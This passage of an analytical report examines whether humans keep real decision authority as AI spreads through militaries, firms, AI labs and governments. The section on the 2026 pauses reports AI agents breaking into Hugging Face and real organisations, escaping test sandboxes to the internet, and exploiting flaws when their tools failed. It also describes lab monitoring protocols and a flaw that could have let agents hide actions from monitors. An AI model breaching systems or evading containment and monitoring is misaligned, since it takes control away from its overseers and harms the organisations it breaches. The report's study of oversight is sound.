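The benefit of speed explains much of the difference. A drone that waits for its pilot after the link fails misses its target. A president who waits can still retaliate from submarines, so her country would gain little by handing over the launch decision. The number of decisions also matters. Armies make thousands of small decisions about targets every day, more than senior people can review, whereas no president has yet had to make a launch decision under attack.

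Armies can also learn from errors in conventional war. A unit that loses ten drones to bad software can change the software the next week, and the enemy's losses show whether autonomy works. There is no such record for nuclear launch decisions, so a government that suspected a machine would decide better could never show it. This lack of evidence protects the norm of human control over launch, and better AI would not easily overcome it.

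Nuclear launch is also the power that rulers least want to share. When the Pentagon automates the last 300 metres of a drone's flight, a sergeant loses some discretion, but an automated launch would take the largest power in the state from the president, who has the authority to forbid it. The rule that "a human gives the order" is also simple, and the same clarity helped to preserve the ban on gas. A requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vaguer, so it can be weakened a little with each new weapon.

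That protection covers little beyond the order itself. Presidents have accepted only minutes to deliberate, prepared options and warnings they can't verify, so the norm has held on launch mainly in its formal sense. Perimeter suggests that even this could weaken if leaders doubt they will survive to decide. Soviet leaders delegated most when they had that doubt, and new weapons that threatened submarines or command posts might give other governments the same fear.

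Autonomous conventional weapons could create that fear. In June 2025, Ukraine's drones struck airfields that held bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Human operators had chosen those targets, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A future swarm that selects its own targets might hit a warning radar or a nuclear command post because it looked like any other military site. The other side's president would then have to decide within minutes whether anyone had intended to hit it.

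## Firms: what happened to human approval as AI took on more work

Firms give an early indication of what governments might do. If competition pushes humans out of decisions anywhere, it should probably do so first in firms, because they compete directly and face few constitutional limits. In most industries, no law specifies who must approve a price, an order or a piece of software.

But when a firm fails, another can take its place. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders and lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. A rival agreed to buy the firm that December, and investors went on trading. An economy can survive many such failures, but a state that automated the wrong decision would be much harder to replace, so governments have more reason to be cautious than firms do.

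### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of human approval under pressure comes from software. Programmers propose each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues normally read before anyone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

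The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The share that the company merged fell from 91 per cent to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Developers chose when to start using AI, so its exact contribution is uncertain. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and company-wide trends account for the rest.

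The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

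For every 100 pull requests the company handled before the mandate, it later handled about 310. At the review rates for each period, people commented on 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310, so they did more careful reviewing in total. But the number with no human review at all rose from 11 to 99.

Like the minister's 200 approvals a day, the silent approvals put a person's name on a decision without showing that she examined it. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so those decisions no longer carried a person's name. Careful human review had become slow. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took more than 114 hours from first draft to completion, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company's overall delays later shrank because fewer changes went through human review.

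The stable revert rate has at least three possible explanations. Human review may never have caught much, the AI reviewers may catch as much as people did, or the damage may take longer to appear than the study lasted. The researchers claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss many defects and capture little about how hard the code will be to maintain. A manager with the same figures would see doubled output and no visible harm, and would have little reason to pay for more human review. The target counted merged changes, so reviewers who took the time to read a change properly made the target harder to meet.

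This was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may have moved less far. But there are signs of the same pressure elsewhere. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78 per cent said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and modify, did not explicitly review most pull requests co-written by a human and an AI before closing them. People with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

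When AI speeds up coding, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a code change takes six hours to write and four to review. If AI writes it ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 4.6, and review takes up 87 per cent of the time. Even instant writing would save only another 36 minutes, so a company that wants more speed has to cut review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more.

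Suppliers can also change the human's role through a default setting. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that from 14 August, Anthropic's coding assistant would by default stop asking most subscribers for permission before every action, and a classifier would approve most actions instead. This moves the user from in the loop to on the loop. Users who had been clicking "yes" without reading may have lost little, but the change could reach a company's staff without the company ever debating it.

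### What it means for Claude to lead research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the term comes from a six-level scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At the level below, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research was at one of these two levels, and none had reached the top level, where AI chooses the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involved.

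Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made these ratings from internal messages and documents. It has an interest in the answer, and outsiders have reason to be wary of its self-assessments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is large enough that the direction is probably right, provided the models applied the same standard to both months, but the 26 per cent figure itself is much less certain.

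People supervise only a small part of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

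Reviewers can properly examine 50 cases a week, unlike the minister with her 200 a day. But software chooses the 50, so reviewers won't see the kinds of mistakes it doesn't recognise. Anthropic could check for such mistakes by also giving reviewers a random sample of unflagged work. The researchers who assign tasks also supervise their own agents, but the published figures do not show how closely.

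At OpenAI, people still seem to contribute to the harder work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that they rarely did high-level planning. This looks like the partnership stage in Altman's chess example, though Anthropic's figures suggest that stage could be short.

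### AI in the boardroom

Most of the evidence about AI at the top of companies comes from demonstrations. In a 2024 experiment by Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge, GPT-4o ran a simulated car company better than the best human players on most measures, but the simulated board fired it sooner because it handled sudden shocks badly. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and it lost real money, but a bad decision could hardly hurt anyone.

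Some companies have added AI to their boards. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed an AI observer with no vote. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The human directors can outvote SKAI, and a single vote rarely decides the outcome. No large listed company appears to have openly given an AI the final say over a merger or its annual budget.

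Company law is one reason humans remain the formal decision-makers in boardrooms. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Code review had no comparable protection, so the software company could drop the human approver without breaking a law. But a board could follow its AI's advice on every major question and still comply with Delaware's law. In a survey of 300 senior American executives that SAP published in 2025, 44 per cent said they would let AI advice override a decision they had already planned. SAP sells business software with AI features, and people who say this in a survey may not do it.

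For years, firms have let software make narrower decisions on its own, such as share trades (as at Knight Capital) and online prices, where people set limits in advance and results arrive quickly. Firms have therefore automated thousands of small decisions but kept people for the few large ones. Armed forces have similarly automated some drone decisions but kept people in charge of nuclear launch.

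### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Some agents had learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and training had rewarded them for finishing the task.

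OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways out of its closed test environment. Nobody had designed those stops as a safeguard, but they gave a person a chance to decide what should happen next. People lose that chance when a more capable agent keeps going.

OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down the service in which agents ran code during training. It then disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment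 and security efforts* described the company's own pauses.

| Company and trigger | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, over the same break-in and the risks of a coming model | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, after an agent in training reached the internet in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
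| Anthropic, after its models breached outside organisations | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |

Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. These pauses were partial, and OpenAI noted that its first one did not halt all research. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

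OpenAI's monitoring rules put the burden of proof on the agents. If software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. A tired or uncertain reviewer therefore stops the agent instead of letting it continue, as a reviewer does by silently approving a pull request. A government could easily copy this rule wherever delay does little harm.

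The September pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of the new defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped to the live internet through unknown flaws, which it then repaired. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

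These episodes are good evidence that executives at leading AI companies still had effective control over whether training continued. They paused it despite working in one of the most competitive industries in the world, so the argument that competition makes any pause impossible is too strong. People regained the power to stop the system, but they did not go back to approving individual actions, and they relied on more AI to tell them when to stop it. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work.

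Self-interest can also explain why the companies paused and why they resumed so quickly. A break-in at another company raises the expected cost of letting agents act unsupervised (*c* in the earlier two-state game), perhaps enough that a company does best to hold back whatever its rivals do. Once engineers fix the flaw, the expected cost falls and the old incentives return. Each pause in the table followed an incident and lasted weeks at most. In each case, the company that decided when it was safe to resume was also losing money by waiting.

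OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a launch over harm the model might do to customers, before any had occurred. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work during these months, so none of this shows what a company would do if it had to hold back for a year while its rivals carried on.

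### Promises to slow down

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators whatever other companies did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators let outsiders see more of what a company is doing but do not slow it down, and the two proposals that might do so depend on rivals. In June Anthropic had similarly called for a verifiable worldwide way to slow or pause development, arguing that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead.

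Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

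Outsiders can check some of the accord, which is the strongest reason to expect it to last. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. A missed date would be as visible as a breach of the ban on gas. The committee also gives the public named people to question after the next incident. All the signatories accepted the same duties, so complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

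The accord provides for audits but sets no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a company can choose an auditor who asks easier questions. The government does have ways to punish a supplier, but it used them in its dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits.

The accord also requires less than the human-authorship norm. None of its four layers limits the pace of development or requires a person to approve anything. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research next year and software did all the monitoring, Anthropic could still comply, as long as the auditor found that the controls worked as intended.

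The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Companies that ignore their voluntary promises risk having them made law, which gives them a reason to comply even while the president opposes new rules. If two rival governments promised each other to keep humans in charge, there would be no legislature above them that could make the promise binding.

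## Civil government: what leaders, ministries and legislatures have done

A legislature can pass laws to keep humans in charge within its own country, and many have. Civil governments also need speed less than armies or software companies do, so the norm that humans make the final decision should be safer there. Even so, leaders and ministries have begun to pass parts of their work to AI, first advice, then drafting and public services. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister but appears to have transferred less authority than countries whose welfare and tax offices let software decide with little publicity.

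### Leaders who ask a chatbot

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT in his work. According to *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025), he wanted a "second opinion" and would ask what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. A good human adviser might raise the same questions, and Kristersson said he still made the decisions.

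Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) describes criticism of the Swedish prime minister's use of AI in government. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things increases the risk of trusting it too much, and said that Swedes had not voted for rule by ChatGPT. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, worried about leaks, but the prime minister's spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went to the AI services.

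Sweden's later restrictions also addressed leaks rather than Dignum's objection. On 26 October 2026 the Government Offices, which include the ministries and the prime minister's office, blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers. Mediafax's *Securitatea datelor* reports that the head of digitalisation cited information security, because the offices had no contract for these services. But *ChatGPT-Sperre in Schweden und der Fall Schatten-KI* points out that staff can still use both models through an approved platform, and that everyone has Microsoft's Copilot. The block therefore restricts which services ministers can send questions to, without limiting how much they rely on the answers.

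Kristersson kept his job after the episode. Parliament approved him again on 30 November 2026, following a September election, with 127 votes for, 158 against and 63 abstentions (Sveriges riksdag, *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister*, 2026). Under Swedish rules, a nominee fails only if at least 175 members vote no. By law, Swedish ministers decide government business together, at meetings of at least five. Nobody outside the government can tell how often a chatbot's answer changed one of those decisions, and Kristersson may not know either, given how persuasive AI is in experiments.

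In the United Arab Emirates, AI advice is part of the Cabinet's official procedure. On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the assistants analyse policies and laws, assess their likely effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They also track how ministries carry out the decisions. A chatbot can influence Kristersson only after he thinks of a question, but the Emirati system can shape the options before a meeting and the account of the results afterwards. Ministers still make the decisions, though the government does not appear to have said how often they reject a recommendation.

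### Who writes the law

An AI system that drafts a law has more influence than one that comments on it, because the draft sets the definitions, exceptions and deadlines, and legislators mostly react to that text. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a measure to stop charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. After it became law, the councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He said his colleagues would not have put it to a vote had they known. The law was short enough for the councillors to judge for themselves, so they were effectively its authors if they read it. They could not have judged a 400-page tax bill for themselves in an afternoon.

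The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI throughout the legislative process. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports on a November speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general. The system would link legislation to court rulings, public services and public opinion, look for gaps in the law, propose drafts, and track the effects of laws in force. Specialists would review the drafts. The government hopes to make the system available in 2027 and to cut the time it takes to issue legislation by up to 70 per cent.

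The UAE government's public statements firmly support the human-authorship norm. A white paper it launched in January 2026 describes AI as an assistant to legislators, with humans as decision-makers "at every critical point" (WAM, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026). Al Hammadi said the same week that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (WAM, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Federal laws would still need the approval of the country's rulers and the president's signature.

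The 70 per cent target makes that promise harder to keep. If a law takes ten months, with six for drafting and four for consultation and review, instant drafting would save 60 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would also mean cutting the time people have for consultation and review from four months to three. The government may be able to save that month by reducing idle time between meetings. But the Federal National Council, the nearest thing the Emirates have to a parliament, is mainly advisory, so few people outside the executive could insist on a slower review.

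In the United States, federal agencies have used AI both to cut rules and to write them. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had built an AI tool and proposed in a presentation using it to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had already used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations in less than two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

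In January 2026 *ProPublica* reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Officials wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said that the rules did not need to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough".

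The case for AI drafting here was therefore speed, not quality. The law still leaves the final decision with an official. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its choice, and courts can strike down a rule that is inadequately explained. These steps can catch a misread statute. They are less likely to reveal an alternative the AI never included in the draft, unless someone outside the agency thinks of it.

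### Services, and decisions that nobody makes

The Emirates' boldest target is to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to *agentic AI*, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced the target in April 2026. In his statement, carried in Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, he called AI an "executive partner" that could carry out actions "without human intervention". In November the Cabinet approved a strategy for reaching the target, along with a shared platform called FedAI. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as managing government processes "with little human intervention". An AI assistant called Mira is due to open to the public in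 March 2027.

In her November speech, Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes an application for a trade licence and issues the licence itself. She said the applicant must get fair treatment, know who is responsible and be able to object to a wrong or biased decision. These are good protections, but they apply after the agent has decided. An official would decide only if the applicant complained, and an applicant who gets a licence by mistake won't complain.

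The 50 per cent target could mean much less than this. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the Emirati lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the target was achievable if it meant services that AI assists, mainly simple, high-volume ones (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). He thought that trust and accountability concerns still held back full autonomy in complex decisions. The project also has a strand for strategy and policy work, with the motto "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Agentic AI*, 2026).

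The Emirates have no general AI law that would determine which of these descriptions applies to a given decision. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* explains that a new authority, approved in June, sets standards for federal bodies but did not come with such a law. The November strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time needed for operations and for developing strategies, and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). None of these goals measures human review. Human review fell behind at the software company that set a similar target by telling its engineers to double their output.

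Other countries already have laws that let software make decisions without a human. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, lets one official, several officials together or an automated process make a decision. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where another law permits them and the official would have had no discretion. Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own, even ones she has never seen.

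The fourth outcome, in which a government openly gives up the human final decision, has therefore already happened for many routine cases. Governments did this through ordinary statutes, which attracted far less attention than a prime minister's use of ChatGPT. Most of the software applies fixed rules, such as an income limit, so these decisions have an agreed measure of success, and governments were likely to give up decisions of that kind first. Germany's ban on automating discretion is a much more important limit, and more capable AI will test it. A system that can weigh a family's circumstances might do better than a tired official, and a finance ministry would have good reason to ask why the law forbids using one.

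### Albania's minister without a signature

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100 per cent" free of corruption, but the government gave no details of human oversight (Reporter.gr, *Ράμα*). Diella had begun as a chatbot for the state's online services. The National Agency for Information Society built it on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*).

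Diella's legal status is much weaker than its title suggests. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, which means they must be adult citizens. The president's decree avoided this problem by making Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", so any power the system has comes through him, and he answers for it. Under ordinary procurement law, the ministry or agency making the purchase awards the contract, and a human official signs it. There appears to be no public record of Diella deciding a tender without a human official.

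The year since has been embarrassing for the government. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed to appear as a website assistant, not a minister. In early 2026 a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that prosecutors are also investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for the theft of public money. That goes beyond what prosecutors have proved, but the investigation exposes the weakness in Rama's argument. Although a program can't take a bribe, the people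 who write the tender conditions, choose its data and maintain its code can.

Rama described Diella more modestly in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that Albania had created it to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Diella shows that a leader can gain attention by claiming to have replaced an officeholder with AI, while the constitution and the procurement rules leave all signing authority with the same officials. It is poor evidence that governments will openly replace officeholders.

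### What constitutions protect

Constitutions generally give offices to persons. The US Constitution vests executive power in a president, who must be a natural-born citizen at least 35 years old. Amending it normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block a change. A government that wanted to make an AI system president would need years of public campaigning. It would also gain very little, because a president can already follow the system's advice without an amendment.

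Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot he called VIC make all the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector can hold office. Miller was one, so the county clerk kept him on the ballot under his own name. The law therefore allowed a candidate to promise to sign whatever a chatbot decided, even though the chatbot itself could not hold office. Miller received about 3 per cent of the vote.

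American law has a rule about how officials must reach decisions. In 1936, in a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The secretary of agriculture could let assistants sift and summarise the evidence, but he had to consider it himself. A lower court later questioned the secretary about how he had studied the record and how much he had consulted his subordinates. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, it said this questioning should never have happened, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes, just as they don't probe a judge's. Under later rulings, courts may allow such questions only in exceptional circumstances, such as a strong showing of bad faith.

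The second ruling stops almost anyone from checking for the effective authorship that the first requires. Courts had decent reasons for holding back, since ministers would spend most of their time testifying if every losing party could question them about what they had read. But as a result, a secretary who approves an AI's recommendation without reading it breaks the 1936 rule with little risk that a court will find out.

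Courts apply a stricter standard to judges. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs. It let his ruling stand because the chatbot had not replaced his reasoning, but it held that AI must never do so. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says of courts that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Judges have to give written reasons in each case, which people can at least compare with the evidence, while a cabinet that sets a budget seldom has to do anything similar.

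Constitutions therefore favour the survival of the norm in form. They make open replacement expensive and leave quiet deference almost free.

### Laws that require a human review

Ordinary laws set out how officials must decide in more detail than constitutions do, at least for decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts "solely" automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A state can still authorise them by statute if it adds safeguards, which is how Sweden's and Germany's automated decisions can be lawful.

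Regulators and courts have made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve everything. European data protection regulators say that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. It held that the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend, even though the bank formally made the final decision.

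Crick notes that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's overseers to know its limits and the danger of automation bias, and to be able to disregard, override or stop it where appropriate. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

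American states have passed a variety of weaker and stronger rules.

| State | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Maryland (2024) | Agencies must list their high-risk AI systems and assess their effects |
| Kentucky (2025) | Agencies must disclose when AI helps to make decisions about people or businesses |
| Texas (2025) | The state must write an ethics code for agencies' AI that covers human oversight |
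| Montana (2025) | A human in a responsible position must review AI decisions that affect a person's rights |
| California (2026) | Employers may not fire a worker on an AI system's decision alone |

Montana's rule comes closest to the human-authorship norm, since it requires a suitable person as well as a review. California's rule covers employers, and its effect will depend on what counts as "alone", since a manager who confirms 40 dismissals in an hour has technically taken part in each one. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and a later president can withdraw the memorandum without Congress.

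Britain relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2025 but kept safeguards for significant decisions that lack "meaningful human involvement". In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the mere presence of a human is not enough for involvement to be meaningful. By that standard, many decisions with a human reviewer should still count as automated. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but the government can ignore these recommendations. Crick adds that someone affected by a decision may not know that AI influenced it, and can hardly challenge it without notice and reasons.

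All these laws protect the person a decision is about, such as a benefit claimant, a borrower or an employee. None requires a cabinet to understand the budget it adopts or a president to question the advice behind a new tariff. The legal duty to review decisions is therefore strongest in routine cases, where an error usually harms a few people, and almost absent for decisions that affect everyone.

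### Four small steps

A ministry's officials can stop making its decisions in practice without intending to break these laws. Suppose a licensing office buys an AI system to help with a backlog. At first the system drafts decision letters, and an official reads each file and edits the draft. The drafts are good, so the office next asks the system for three ranked options, and officials begin to choose from the list instead of working out their own answer.

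In the third step, the top option takes effect after 48 hours unless an official objects. This clears the backlog, and objections are rare. Finally, the office stops sending officials the cases they always approve, so they see only the 2 per cent that the software marks as unusual. The same manager could give an auditor a sensible reason for each change. The software then decides 98 per cent of cases and chooses which ones a human will see.

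The British Home Office's system for immigration enforcement cases shows how a small design choice can push officials towards the third step. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International in 2024 indicated that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected one of the system's recommendations, but only had to click a button to accept it. The Home Office said that a person reviewed every recommendation. That is compatible with the documents, but an official with a long queue had a reason to accept recommendations, because accepting them took less work.

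| Step | What the official still does | Record that would show whether she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Reads the file and edits the text | Share of drafts that go out unchanged |
| Ranking options | Chooses from a list | How often she picks something other than the first option |
| Default approval | Objects within a time limit | Share of recommendations overridden, and minutes per case |
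| Review by exception | Handles cases that the software selects | Errors in a random sample of the cases she never saw |

A ministry can also reverse these steps, but only if it still employs people who can decide cases without the system. It therefore also needs a record of how many cases its staff can handle correctly on their own. If that number falls each year, the ministry is losing its ability to reverse the steps, regardless of its rules on human control.

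### Numbers that governments rarely publish

Outsiders have occasionally obtained an *override rate*, the share of recommendations that officials reject. From 2014 Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Poland scrapped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis. In Spain, police use a program, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers are supposed to correct the score when the evidence suggests a different risk, but officials told *The New York Times* in 2024 that officers accept it about 95 per cent of the time.

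A low override rate is ambiguous, like the record of the minister who rejects nothing for a year, but an independent audit can narrow down what it means. If officials overrode a share *v* of the recommendations and the audit finds that a share *e* were wrong, the officials caught at most *v*/*e* of the errors. For example, if they overrode 0.6 per cent and the audit finds that 6 per cent were wrong, they caught at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if some overrides were unjustified.

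Time per decision is useful for the same reason, and software already records it. A 4,000-word file takes about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the median approval of such a file took two minutes, officials did not read most of them in full.

Any of these numbers could mislead if a ministry turned it into a target. Officials told to override 5 per cent of recommendations could reject a few harmless ones each day, and officials told to spend ten minutes on a case could leave it open on their screens without reviewing it. Good results on planted errors, or on cases decided without the system, are much harder to fake, provided that an outside auditor chooses the cases.

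No national government appears to regularly publish override rates, time per decision or unaided capacity. American agencies publish lists of their AI systems. Under Britain's transparency standard for algorithms, public bodies are meant to describe how humans review a system's output, but these descriptions do not show whether the review ever changes the outcome.

Ministries have little reason to publish how often officials override the software, because a low rate suggests that officials approve whatever they see and a high one suggests that the ministry bought a bad system. A legislature could make publication a condition of funding, since it already approves the money for these systems. It would also have to be ready to pay for more reviewers if the override rate was too low, or to admit that the software was making the decisions.

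## What the public and forecasters say

Legislatures will probably make ministries publish how often officials override AI advice only if voters care whether a person is really deciding. In most surveys, people want humans to make public decisions, and they accept AI much more readily as an adviser than as a decision-maker. But pollsters usually ask who should have the final say, so their results are a much better measure of support for humans formally having the final say than of support for humans really making the decision.

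### How wording changes the answer

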